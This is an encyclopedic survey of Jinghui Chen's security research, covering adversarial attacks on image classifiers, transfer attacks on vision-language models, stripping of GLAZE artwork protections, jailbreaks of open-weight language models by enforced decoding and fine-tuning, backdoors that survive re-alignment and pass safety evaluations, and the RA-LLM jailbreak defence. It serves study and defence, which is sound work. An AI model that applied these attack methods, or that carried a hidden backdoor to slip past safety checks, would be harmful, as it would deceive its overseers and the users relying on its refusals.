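# Jinghui Chen's research on jailbreaks, backdoors and the fragility of open-weight model alignment

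## Jinghui Chen's career and the study of adversarial perturbations

Jinghui Chen is a computer scientist at Penn State University who works on machine learning security, studying how deliberate interference makes models fail and what training or engineering makes them resist it. Chen's early papers are about image classifiers that mislabel a picture after a change too small to notice. Since about 2023, much of Chen's work has been about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ways to break or repair their safety training.

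Chen received a B.E. from the University of Science and Technology of China in 2015 and a PhD in computer science from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2021, under Quanquan Gu, then joined Penn State's College of Information Sciences and Technology as an assistant professor. Penn State's *Jinghui Chen* page also lists an affiliation with the university's Center for Socially Responsible Artificial Intelligence. Much of the early work with Gu is on optimisation, the mathematics of finding the lowest point of a function, and the attack papers draw on it. Chen described later aims in the abstract for Penn State's *IST Research Talk* (2024), a lecture on 5 September called "Trustworthy Machine Learning in the Era of Generative AI". According to Chen, generative models have trustworthiness problems that keep people from relying on them in real applications. The talk focused on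 "evaluating and mitigating safety concerns" and on steering the personality and behaviour of models.

Computer scientists usually put the person who did most of the work first on a paper and the supervising researcher last. On Chen's own publication list, Chen is first or joint first author on the early attack papers with Gu. Chen is last author on much of the language-model work from Penn State, including RA-LLM, a defence against jailbreaks, and BiPO, a method for steering a model's behaviour. On collaborations Chen is often in the middle. *Jailbreak Open-Sourced Large Language Models via Enforced Decoding* (2024), for instance, lists Hangfan Zhang first and Chen seventh of eight.

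### Alignment, open weights, jailbreaks and backdoors

In this literature, alignment means training a language model to follow its developer's intentions, which include refusing harmful requests. A model trained only on web text will continue almost any text it receives, so developers align it in a separate, later stage.

An open-weight model has publicly available parameters (the numbers set during training), so anyone can download, run and retrain it. Chen's papers call such models "open-sourced". The developer of a closed model can filter requests, keep logs and cut off users, but has none of these controls over downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

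A jailbreak is an input written to make an aligned model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. It works through the text alone, without changing the model's parameters. Researchers score jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the unwanted output. Evaluating a defended model also requires the benign answering rate, the share of harmless requests it still answers, because a model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak but be useless.

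A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Planting one requires access to the model's training or parameters, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably see only normal behaviour. Someone who suspects that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests can try re-alignment, which is further training on safe examples meant to restore those refusals.

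### What an adversarial perturbation is

Jailbreaks have an older relative in computer vision. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a model give a wrong or unwanted output. Write x for an image, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote the size of the change, and ε is the attacker's budget, the maximum size allowed. Chen's image papers mostly use the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any pixel value. The attacker may therefore change every pixel, but none by more than ε. For small photographs with pixel values from 0 to 1, a common budget is 0.031, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels. A targeted attack is stricter because the classifier must output a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

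The definition doesn't specify how much the attacker knows. Researchers specify this in a threat model, which states what an attacker knows, can do and wants. In *RayS*, Chen and Gu (2020) sort attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which give the direction and rate at which the model's error changes as each pixel changes. A black-box attacker, in their usage, receives only the scores that the model assigns to the possible labels. A hard-label attacker receives only the final label, which Chen and Gu consider the hardest case and the most realistic one for attacks on a deployed system. For an open-weight model, the white-box case is the realistic one, because anyone who downloads the model has its parameters.

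### Attacks on image classifiers

An attacker who has the model's gradients can search for x′ by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the label the attacker wants. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a step along the gradient, often lands outside the budget, and then moves back to the nearest permitted point. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), on which Chen was first author, pointed out that the result tends to sit at the edge of the permitted region. The paper replaced PGD with a variant of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a constrained optimisation method from 1956.

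At each step the algorithm treats the loss as if it were a straight slope, finds the permitted point where that slope is lowest, and moves a fraction γ of the way there. Under the L∞ norm the lowest point has a simple formula, and the update becomes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · ε · sign(mₜ) − γ · (xₜ − x₀),

where x₀ is the original image and mₜ is a running average of the gradients so far. The middle term pushes the image towards the wrong label. The last term pulls it back towards the original, and this is why the final change tends to be small. For γ between 0 and 1 each new image lies between two permitted points, so the algorithm never leaves the permitted region and has no need of PGD's correction.

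Chen and colleagues proved that the method approaches a stationary point, where no small permitted move lowers the loss to first order, at a rate of O(1/√T) in the number of steps T, so quadrupling the steps halves the bound. The proof assumes a smooth loss, which they concede does not hold for neural networks in general, and a stationary point may not be a successful attack. The experiments are better evidence of practical value. On 250 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 0.05, PGD and Frank-Wolfe both made a standard classifier choose the intended wrong label every time, but the average change was 0.019 for Frank-Wolfe and 0.049 for PGD. The difference was slight on handwritten digits. Researchers still study the approach, and *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) cites the conference version.

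The same paper includes a black-box version of the attack, which estimates the gradient by comparing the model's scores at nearby points. It needed about 15,000 queries for an average ImageNet picture. A hard-label attacker, who sees only the model's chosen label, cannot estimate the gradient this way because a slightly altered picture nearly always gets the same label. Labels are informative only at the decision boundary, where a tiny change can switch the label.

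RayS therefore looks for the boundary directly. The attacker moves in a straight line from the original image until the label changes, notes the distance, and then tries other directions to find a shorter distance. Chen and Gu made the search manageable by allowing only directions in which every pixel moves up or down by the same amount, and by testing each new direction with a single query before measuring it. If the image at the current best distance in that direction still has its correct label, the direction cannot be better and the search drops it. Against ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of test images within 10,000 queries, compared with 36.0% for the best earlier hard-label attack tested.

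RayS was more consequential as a check on defences. The leading defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. Researchers usually measure its success by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. If the attack happens to work badly against one model, that model will look more robust than it is. The thorough remedy is an adaptive attack, which is tailored to the defence but takes skill and time to design. RayS, by contrast, has no settings to tune apart from the number of queries.

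Chen and Gu ran RayS against five defended classifiers on 1,000 small photographs. Against the two best-established defences it did slightly worse than PGD, as expected given that it has much less information. Against three newer ones it did much better, with robust accuracy up to 28 percentage points lower than under PGD. One of the three had scored 75.3% under PGD, which looked like a large advance on the 50.6% of ordinary adversarial training, but it scored 46.9% under RayS. Chen and Gu explain this partly by the fact that PGD follows a loss that is only a proxy for the attacker's real goal. Two altered images can have the same loss even though one is much closer to a wrong label, whereas distances to the boundary are directly comparable. Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on a classifier's true robustness, so a better attack might bring the 46.9% down too.

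### Network width and robustness

Robust accuracy also combines two properties, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) separated in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* Chen shares first authorship with Boxi Wu. The common belief was that adversarial training needs wide networks, which have many units in each layer. An image counts as robust when the classifier labels it correctly and keeps that label under every change within the budget. Natural accuracy is the share of images labeled correctly without any attack. Perturbation stability, a term the paper introduced, is the share of images whose label stays the same under every change within the budget, even if the label is wrong, so a classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable despite being nearly useless.

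Adversarial training balances the two through a weight λ:

total loss = natural loss + λ × (increase in loss under the worst permitted perturbation).

Wu and colleagues trained networks of three widths with λ set to 6, the commonly used value. Natural accuracy rose from 76.3% in the narrowest network to 84.9% in the widest, which was ten times as wide, while stability fell from 69.3% to 67.3%. Robust accuracy did not improve between the middle width and the widest.

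They tried to explain this with the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the loss can change as the image moves within the budget. If this constant is L, the worst perturbation can raise the loss by at most εL. Using a theory of very wide networks whose parameters stay close to their starting values, they showed that the relevant gradient is at most of order √(mH), where m is the network's width and H its depth. This upper bound allows wider networks to be steeper but doesn't prove that they are, so the argument relies on measurements made during training, in which wider networks did have larger constants.

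Raising λ along with the width corrects this. Increasing λ from 6 to 18 lifted the widest network's robust accuracy from 54.18% to 56.43%. Finding the right value by trial means training a large network several times, so the authors proposed Width Adjusted Regularization, which tunes λ on a narrow network, records the ratio between the two parts of the loss, and then adjusts λ automatically while training the wide network to keep that ratio the same. This matched the hand-tuned result in 50 hours of computing instead of 192. Even with the old λ, the widest network beat the narrowest by more than six points, but people who carried settings over from small networks were losing part of the benefit of width.

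### Attacks that transfer from public models

Vision-language models take an image and text together, such as a photograph and a question about it. Instead of training one from scratch, developers usually download a public pre-trained model and fine-tune it, or train it further on their own data for their own task. Even if the fine-tuned model is private, an attacker can compute gradients on the public original and use them to craft a perturbation. The perturbation transfers if it also works on the fine-tuned model.

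Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested this in *VLATTACK* on five pre-trained models (BLIP, CLIP, ViLT, OFA and UniTAB). Chen is seventh of the nine authors. Their method alters the picture and text to move the public model's internal representation of the input far from its normal value. It had the highest attack success rate on all six tasks: answering questions about pictures, judging whether a picture supports a statement, reasoning about pairs of pictures, locating a described object, writing captions and classifying images. When ViLT answered questions about photographs, the rate was 78.05%, against 50.36% for the best earlier method, with at most one word changed in the question.

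To reach that figure, the attacker sent trial inputs to the private model to see whether they worked, so the public parent was not the only source of information. The automatic score can also overstate success, because it counts any answer that no longer matches the reference, even if the new answer is acceptable. Yin and colleagues showed 650 of the attacked ViLT examples to human raters, who called 307 of the answers definitely correct and 287 definitely wrong, a success rate of 44%. The strongest earlier method produced 179 definitely wrong answers.

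The follow-up, *VQAttack* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2024), on which Chen was sixth of eight authors, attacked only question answering, on five models and two datasets. It sent no trial inputs to the target and instead computed every perturbation on a public model. When the target was built from a different pre-trained model, the average success rate was between 22% and 34%, depending on which public model the attacker started from. When the target was a fine-tuned copy of that public model, the success rate on VQAv2, the larger dataset, was between 62% and 79%.

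The difference between those two ranges matters to anyone who builds on public models. Fine-tuning changes the parameters and the task, but it leaves enough of the original model intact for its weaknesses to carry over. Keeping the fine-tuned parameters secret gives less protection than it seems to if an attacker can guess which public model they came from. A developer could start from a less obvious model, but attack success rates of 22% to 34% across unrelated models would still be high for any important service. Yin, Chen and others later worked on defense, using adversarial training to protect multimodal models against jailbreaks.

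### Perturbations as protection: IMPRESS

Artists and people in photographs can also use perturbations to protect themselves against diffusion models, the image generators that learn to turn random noise into pictures. Someone can fine-tune such a model on a few dozen of a painter's works to imitate the painter's style, or use it to add a false background to a photograph of a real person. GLAZE and PhotoGuard add an invisible perturbation to a picture before its owner publishes it. GLAZE aims to make the model learn a different style from the artist's own, while PhotoGuard aims to spoil any edit of the photograph.

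In *IMPRESS*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), with Chen as last author, tested how well these protections survive an attempt to remove them. Many diffusion models compress a picture into a short code and later expand the code back into a picture. An ordinary picture that passes through the model without any instruction comes out nearly unchanged, but a protected picture does not, because the perturbation works by giving the picture a misleading code. For example, a Monet protected with GLAZE still looks like a Monet to a person, but it comes back from the model with visible traces of the style that GLAZE aimed for, in this case Picasso's Cubism. IMPRESS exploits this difference by searching for a picture that looks like the protected one and that the model also reproduces faithfully.

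To test IMPRESS against GLAZE, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion on 24 works by each of eight painters and used an automatic classifier to judge whether the imitations had the right style. Imitations based on unprotected works passed 90.8% of the time. GLAZE cut this to 42.5%, and cleaning the protected works with IMPRESS raised it to 87.0%. The PhotoGuard results are less clear. Cao and colleagues measured how similar an edit of the protected photograph was to an edit of the unprotected one, with 1 meaning identical. Protected photographs scored 0.41 and cleaned ones 0.49, but saving the file as a heavily compressed JPEG gave 0.52. They take this as a sign that PhotoGuard's perturbations are fragile in any case, but it also means that IMPRESS adds little against PhotoGuard.

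The GLAZE result also has limits. The authors rebuilt GLAZE from its published description and did not test the developers' software. Their main tests used a single target style, Picasso's Cubism, which gave the best protection of any single style they tried. When they instead picked target styles by GLAZE's own procedure, as far as they could reconstruct it, imitations passed 59.8% of the time before cleaning and 87.9% after. Protection in the main tests also varied between painters, with imitations passing 2% of the time for Pissarro and 78% for Dürer. All eight painters are historical, and Stable Diffusion had quite possibly been trained on their work, which would make them easier to imitate than a living artist with a small following.

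Developers of protections could respond by designing perturbations that leave no inconsistency behind. Cao and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty for poor reconstruction to GLAZE's objective. At the best setting, imitations passed 40.8% of the time before cleaning and 81.9% after it, so the penalty helped by only about five points. A much heavier penalty undermined the protection, and imitations passed 77.1% of the time even without cleaning. The researchers suspect that the two aims conflict, because GLAZE works by making the model encode the picture wrongly, while faithful reconstruction requires a correct encoding. They tried only a simple adaptation, and specialists in protection may find a better one. That would not help artists with pictures they have already published under the older scheme, because the copies in circulation keep their original perturbation.

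## Whether alignment prevents misuse of open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight language model cannot recall or repair the copies that people have downloaded, so any lasting safeguard has to be in the parameters themselves. In *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Guo and colleagues, including Chen, concluded that alignment does not provide such a safeguard. The paper appeared at the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics as *Jailbreak Open-Sourced Large Language Models via Enforced Decoding*.

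### The argument from control of the weights

Developers train language models on huge collections of public text, which inevitably include harmful material, and the models learn from it. Alignment then makes refusal the most likely response to a harmful request, but it doesn't remove what the model learned from that material.

Anyone who runs a downloaded model controls the software that turns its parameters into text, and can therefore interfere with how it generates an answer. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can afford to run the model, on rented computers if necessary, but has no expertise in the harmful subject. The attacker can leave out any tools that screen or rewrite suspicious prompts. The model's refusals therefore restrict only people who use it as its developer released it.

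The researchers tested four open-weight models with six or seven billion parameters, all popular or highly ranked in 2023, on a standard set of 520 harmful requests. Without retraining the models or writing elaborate prompts, they got each one to answer most of the requests harmfully. They also extracted email addresses and phone numbers, some of them real, which is good evidence that training data was still recoverable after alignment. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, so the experiment shows that the models stopped refusing, but not that a criminal could have used the answers.

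Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, made GPT-3.5 Turbo respond to nearly any harmful instruction by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. That model was closed, so OpenAI could inspect customers' fine-tuning data or withdraw the fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data also weakened the model's refusals, though less, so a developer can weaken them by accident.

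The conclusion now looks too mild. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Someone without the skill or equipment to alter a model can download one that someone else has altered.

### Filtering the training data

The first premise describes how developers usually train models, but they could train them differently. Zhang and colleagues suggested removing harmful material before training, but noted that this would not change models already released.

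O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering training data on biology that might be relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the data. A keyword list flagged any document with at least two suspicious terms. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set, while a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

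O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the parameters) and about 300 million tokens (word fragments). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose dangerous knowledge had been suppressed after training. That is still not much, since the retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The researchers expect good training text to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. The benchmark that supplied their text cost over $200,000 to make, and actually dangerous material should be harder to assemble, though how much an attacker would need is unknown.

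Filtering whole documents out of training data is imprecise, because a harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model was still tiny by current standards. Filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, although some researchers had feared that a model must know a subject to recognise what to refuse.

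Filtering out only part of the relevant training data may achieve nothing. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, an open-weight model, it cut several biology datasets by roughly half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no substantial difference in biology. Halving the data leaves plenty to learn from, so the result is compatible with those of O'Brien and colleagues.

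A more basic weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, largely prevented this. None of the defences worked when the researchers combined supplied text with retraining.

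Filtering also does not seem to work on dispositions. In earlier experiments, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas toxicity, or readiness to comply with a harmful request, does not depend on any particular fact. If they are right, filtering addresses only part of the 2023 argument, because the 520 requests included fraud and racism, which need little specialist knowledge.

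### Safeguards that resist retraining

Developers who have already trained a model on dangerous material can try to make its safeguards hard to remove. Researchers who propose methods for doing this often report that they withstand hostile retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues write that when other researchers attack these methods, the best hold for only several hundred steps, and that methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Part of the disagreement comes from inconsistent testing. *TamperBench* (2026) aims to fix this by testing 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering.

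Casper and colleagues don't expect any safeguard to be permanent, because enough retraining on enough data can undo all of them. The realistic aim is to make that retraining expensive, but even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. The premise about control has therefore held up well, while the premise about knowledge now depends partly on whether developers choose to filter their training data thoroughly.

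### Marginal risk and the capability of open models

A critic can accept all of this and still deny that releasing weights does much harm. Such a critic would judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what closed models, older open models, search engines and textbooks already allow. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk, but judged that there was too little research to determine it for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure.

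The strongest reply to Zhang and colleagues is that a model may add nothing to what criminals can already do. This doesn't refute their finding, because alignment may still fail to prevent misuse of such a model.

OpenAI applied the test to gpt-oss before releasing it. Wallace and colleagues retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, assuming an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. The retrained model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on nearly all of the company's own biology tests and roughly matched it on tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit. In biology, it matched or slightly outperformed the best open models. The researchers concluded that the release would add little, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

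Two choices bias that comparison in opposite directions. The researchers did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably understated what attackers could already get from them. But they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker could get by bypassing o3's safeguards. If closed models' safeguards work reasonably well, many people can't get that level of help, and an open model of equal ability adds more to what they can do than the scores suggest.

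Marginal risk also depends on when someone measures it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that small increases can add up over successive releases even if each looks acceptable, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *TamperBench* put the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones at several months in February 2026, and Casper and colleagues put it at 6 to 12 months, from estimates published in 2024 and 2025. In August 2025 OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed system, as highly capable in biology. If the lag was no more than a year, open models had caught up with that system by about August 2026, so a finding of low marginal risk for 2025 models can't settle the question for current ones.

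Some developers of open models have become more cautious. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework with the research group Concordia AI, released GLM-5.3 in stages because of its potential for misuse. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and released the weights last. Tse and colleagues also point out that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now limits the direct risk mostly to well-resourced groups. But such a group could publish its altered version for others to use.

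### What a safety evaluation can show

It is at least easy to notice when an altered model has stopped refusing harmful requests. Someone who sends it a few dozen will see it comply, and can then withhold the model or try to re-align it. A model with a backdoor could pass the same check, and even a much larger one.

Suppose an evaluator draws 300 harmful requests at random and the model refuses every one. If its true failure rate on such requests were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This bound applies only to the kind of requests the evaluator drew. If none contained the trigger, the result would have been the same even if the model failed on every triggered request.

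Testing more random requests is a poor remedy. If the trigger occurs by chance in one request in a million, a set of 300 has about a 0.03% chance of including it. The model's average failure rate might then be as low as one in a million, well within the evaluator's bound, even though an attacker who knows the trigger can make the model fail every time. Re-alignment has much the same limitation, because its safe examples will normally lack the trigger too. Cao, Cao and Chen (2024), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, showed that a language model can pass a safety evaluation and keep a hidden unaligned behaviour through re-alignment.

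### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender who can't wait for a backdoor's trigger to appear can search for it. In image models, this search resembles the attacks in Chen's early work, because a trigger acts like an adversarial perturbation that works on every image. *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (Chai and Chen, 2022) uses this similarity to remove backdoors. It assumes the defender has a classifier from an untrusted source and a few clean, correctly labelled images like those in the training set, but doesn't know whether the classifier has a backdoor or which label the attacker wants.

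Write θ for the model's parameters and L for its error on the correct labels. The method gives each parameter a multiplier between 0 and 1, collected in a mask m, and solves

min over m of: α · L(x; m ⊙ θ) + β · [max over Δ of L(x + Δ; m ⊙ θ)] + γ · ‖m‖₁, with ‖Δ‖₁ ≤ τ.

The symbol ⊙ means that each parameter is multiplied by its own entry in the mask. The inner maximum finds the single change Δ, of total size at most τ, that does the most damage when added to every image. Δ stands in for the unknown trigger. The outer minimum scales down the parameters that make Δ effective, while the first term protects accuracy on clean images and the last pushes the mask entries towards zero. The two searches alternate. An earlier method removed whole neurons, which in small networks also destroyed much of what the classifier needed for clean images.

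Chai and Chen tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with one clean image per class. Five different backdoors had attack success rates of 98% to 100% before treatment and 9% to 11% after it. A classifier with no backdoor would give the attacker's label to about 10% of the images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 88% to between 70% and 78%, but with 500 clean images it stayed between 84% and 86%. The method was less reliable on a small network, where one nearly invisible trigger still worked 20% to 45% of the time when the defender had between 50 and 500 clean images. Chai and Chen left open whether an attacker who knew the method could defeat it.

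Text is harder to search because words are discrete, and no small step leads from one word to the next. Earlier defences for language models tried to reconstruct the trigger and then retrained the model to ignore it, but the words they recovered often had little to do with the real trigger. Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *PromptFix*, with Chen as last author, avoided reconstruction. They left the model's parameters alone and put a learned sequence of vectors, the fixing prompt p, in front of every input. A second sequence, t, plays the part of the trigger. It consists of weighted mixtures of words, so it can change gradually. For an input x with correct label y and attacker's label y′, the core of the method is

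min over p of: w · L(p ⊕ x, y) − [min over t of L(p ⊕ t ⊕ x, y′)],

where L is now the error relative to the label in the brackets, w is a weight and ⊕ joins sequences. The inner search finds the t that best produces the attacker's label. The outer search looks for a p that makes even this t fail while ordinary inputs keep their correct labels. With only a few examples, p could easily distort the model's behaviour on everything else, so a further term keeps the model's internal summary of each clean input close to what it was without p. The suspect model supplies that reference itself, and the defender needs no clean copy.

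Zhang, Xi and colleagues report attack success rates comparable to or lower than those of earlier removal methods, with better accuracy when few examples are available. However, the method is for models that sort text into fixed classes, and its algorithm takes the attacker's label as an input. A chatbot with a hidden tendency to answer harmful requests has no such label, so the defender would first have to guess the hidden behaviour to give the inner search a target.

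The later backdoor papers on Chen's publication list, from 2024 and 2025, are about attacks. In the wider field, Casper and colleagues noted in 2026 that researchers had yet to test tamper-resistant training against the insertion of backdoors. They also describe proof of training, which doesn't involve searching for a trigger. A developer publishes a cryptographic record showing that a stated process produced the model, without revealing private details. This suits open-weight models, which often pass through several hands before anyone uses them, because a user could reject a copy with an unexplained alteration. The user still has to trust the stated process, since the proof would be valid even if someone had put a backdoor in the model by slipping poisoned examples into the original training data without the developer's knowledge.

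## Making refusals harder to bypass: RA-LLM and later defences

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can put a check between the user and the model. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023), presented at the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, introduced such a check, called RA-LLM. It relies on the refusals the model already has, so the company doesn't need to retrain the model or use a second one to judge its answers. RA-LLM protects a hosted service but not the weights, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the check out.

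### How RA-LLM checks a request

Many jailbreaks consist of a harmful request and some added text that stops the model from refusing it. Like the adversarial perturbations in Chen's image papers, the added text often works only in its exact form, so the model refuses again once a few words are removed. The model can usually still answer a harmless request that has lost a few words.

RA-LLM first sends the request to the model unchanged and applies an alignment check, which looks for a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry" at the start of the answer. If the model has refused, RA-LLM rejects the request. Otherwise it makes n copies of the request, deletes a random share p of the tokens from each, and sends the shortened copies to the model. It then rejects the request if

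(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n > t,

where sᵢ is 1 if the model refuses copy i and 0 if it doesn't. If the request passes, the user receives the answer to the original, undamaged version. The model generates only ten tokens for each copy, because refusals nearly always show in the first few words.

The default settings are n = 20, p = 0.3 and t = 0.2, so RA-LLM rejects a request if the model refuses at least five of its 20 shortened copies. If the model refuses each copy of a harmless request with probability 0.05, RA-LLM rejects the request about 0.3% of the time. If it refuses each copy of a jailbreak with probability 0.5, RA-LLM rejects the jailbreak about 99% of the time. Testing many copies therefore lets RA-LLM separate the two kinds of request almost every time, even when their refusal rates differ only moderately.

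The threshold can't be zero, because deletion sometimes garbles a harmless question. In an example from Cao and colleagues, "Do you like apples?" becomes "Do you apples?", and a model may reply that it cannot answer. The alignment check uses only the opening words of the reply, so it counts this as a refusal. If such replies raised the refusal rate for harmless copies from 5% to 10%, RA-LLM would reject about 4% of harmless requests, more than ten times as many as at 5%.

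### Results on models from 2023

Cao and colleagues tested RA-LLM mainly on the open-weight models Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave a meaningful answer without a stock refusal. GCG, the best-known attack of the time, searches for a suffix that usually looks like gibberish. AutoDAN and TAP produce readable prompts. The handcrafted prompts were the five that users of a jailbreak-sharing website rated highest in September 2023.

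| Attack | Vicuna-7B alone | Vicuna-7B with RA-LLM | Guanaco-7B alone | Guanaco-7B with RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, optimised for each request | 98.7% | 10.7% | 96.0% | 6.7% |
| GCG, one prompt for many requests | 83.3% | 11.3% | 78.7% | 8.7% |
| Handcrafted prompts | 98.7% | 12.0% | 94.7% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 98.0% | 16.0% | 98.0% | 12.7% |
| AutoDAN | 90.7% | 42.0% | 98.7% | 16.7% |

On GPT-3.5, a closed model, the handcrafted prompts succeeded 82% of the time without RA-LLM and 8% with it. RA-LLM was weakest against AutoDAN on Vicuna, where more than 40% of attacks still succeeded. The handcrafted test is also narrow, because its 150 samples use only five prompts, each paired with 30 different questions.

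A simpler defence rejects prompts with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. It stopped all the GCG suffixes on Vicuna and all but 4% on Guanaco, which is better than RA-LLM did. But it stopped none of the handcrafted prompts, because they were in ordinary English. RA-LLM worked reasonably well against both kinds of attack.

The researchers measured the benign answering rate with 150 questions that people had typed into Bing. The rate fell from 99.3% to 98.7% on Vicuna and from 95.3% to 92.0% on Guanaco, and stayed at 99.3% on GPT-3.5. Raising t to 0.35 removed the loss on Vicuna, but 15.3% of GCG attacks then succeeded. Ordinary search questions are an easy test, though. A model is more likely to refuse a damaged copy of a nurse's harmless question about overdoses, and these results are little help in predicting how often that would happen.

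The reported slowdown also somewhat understates the delay in ordinary use. RA-LLM added less than 20% to the normal response time, but Cao and colleagues measured this on attacks, where the check stops once enough copies have been refused. A harmless request requires all or nearly all of the 20 copies, and the full check added 42% to 44%. For a company that pays by the token, they estimated the extra cost at 1.25 times the original bill under GPT-4's prices at the time, so the total more than doubled. Their formula gives a much higher figure for long inputs. Twenty copies at 70% of the original length contain 14 times as many tokens as the request, so a one-line answer about a long document could cost the company nearly 15 times as much as before.

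### What the theorem guarantees

Cao and colleagues also proved a theorem about when RA-LLM must reject a jailbreak. Let the harmful request have N tokens, and let the attacker insert M consecutive tokens anywhere in it. Now replace the attacker's tokens with meaningless padding, and write q for the probability that the model refuses a randomly shortened copy of the padded request, taking the position of the padding that makes q lowest. Theorem 3.1 states that RA-LLM, given enough copies, rejects the jailbreak if N ≥ M(1 − p)/p and

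q > t + c.

The proof in the paper's appendix shows what c has to be. With k = (N + M)(1 − p) for the number of tokens that each copy keeps,

c = 1 − C(N, k) / C(N + M, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of possible copies whose k tokens all come from the original request. So 1 − c is the chance that deletion removes every one of the attacker's tokens, and c is the chance that at least one survives. The condition on N only ensures that removing them all is possible.

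If none of the attacker's tokens remain, the shortened jailbreak is identical to a shortened padded request, so the model refuses both equally often. If any remain, the proof uses the worst case, in which the model never refuses. The attack can therefore lower the refusal probability by at most c, which leaves it above t.

That worst case makes the guarantee very narrow. Since q can't exceed 1, the condition can hold only if 1 − c is greater than t, which is 0.2 by default. If RA-LLM deletes 30 tokens from a 100-token jailbreak, the chance of deleting one particular token is 0.30. The theorem can therefore cover an attacker who adds one token, provided the model refuses more than 90% of the shortened padded copies. If the attacker adds two tokens, the chance of deleting both is (30/100) × (29/99), or about 0.088, and the condition fails however reliably the model refuses. A longer request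 doesn't help, because the chance always stays below 0.3², or 0.09.

Deleting more tokens would extend the guarantee to longer suffixes, but to cover a 20-token suffix with the same threshold, RA-LLM would have to delete more than 92% of the tokens, leaving hardly anything of a harmless question. The evidence for every result in the table is therefore experimental. Those attacks added many tokens, some of which survived in practically every copy, and RA-LLM usually stopped them because the surviving pieces no longer worked. The theorem doesn't predict this, and a better attack might still work after losing some of its tokens.

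### Requests that the model would not refuse

The theorem and the method both assume that the model would refuse the harmful request if asked plainly. Deletion can only restore a refusal the model would already give. If alignment never covered a subject, or if someone has trained the refusals away, the model will mostly answer the shortened copies too.

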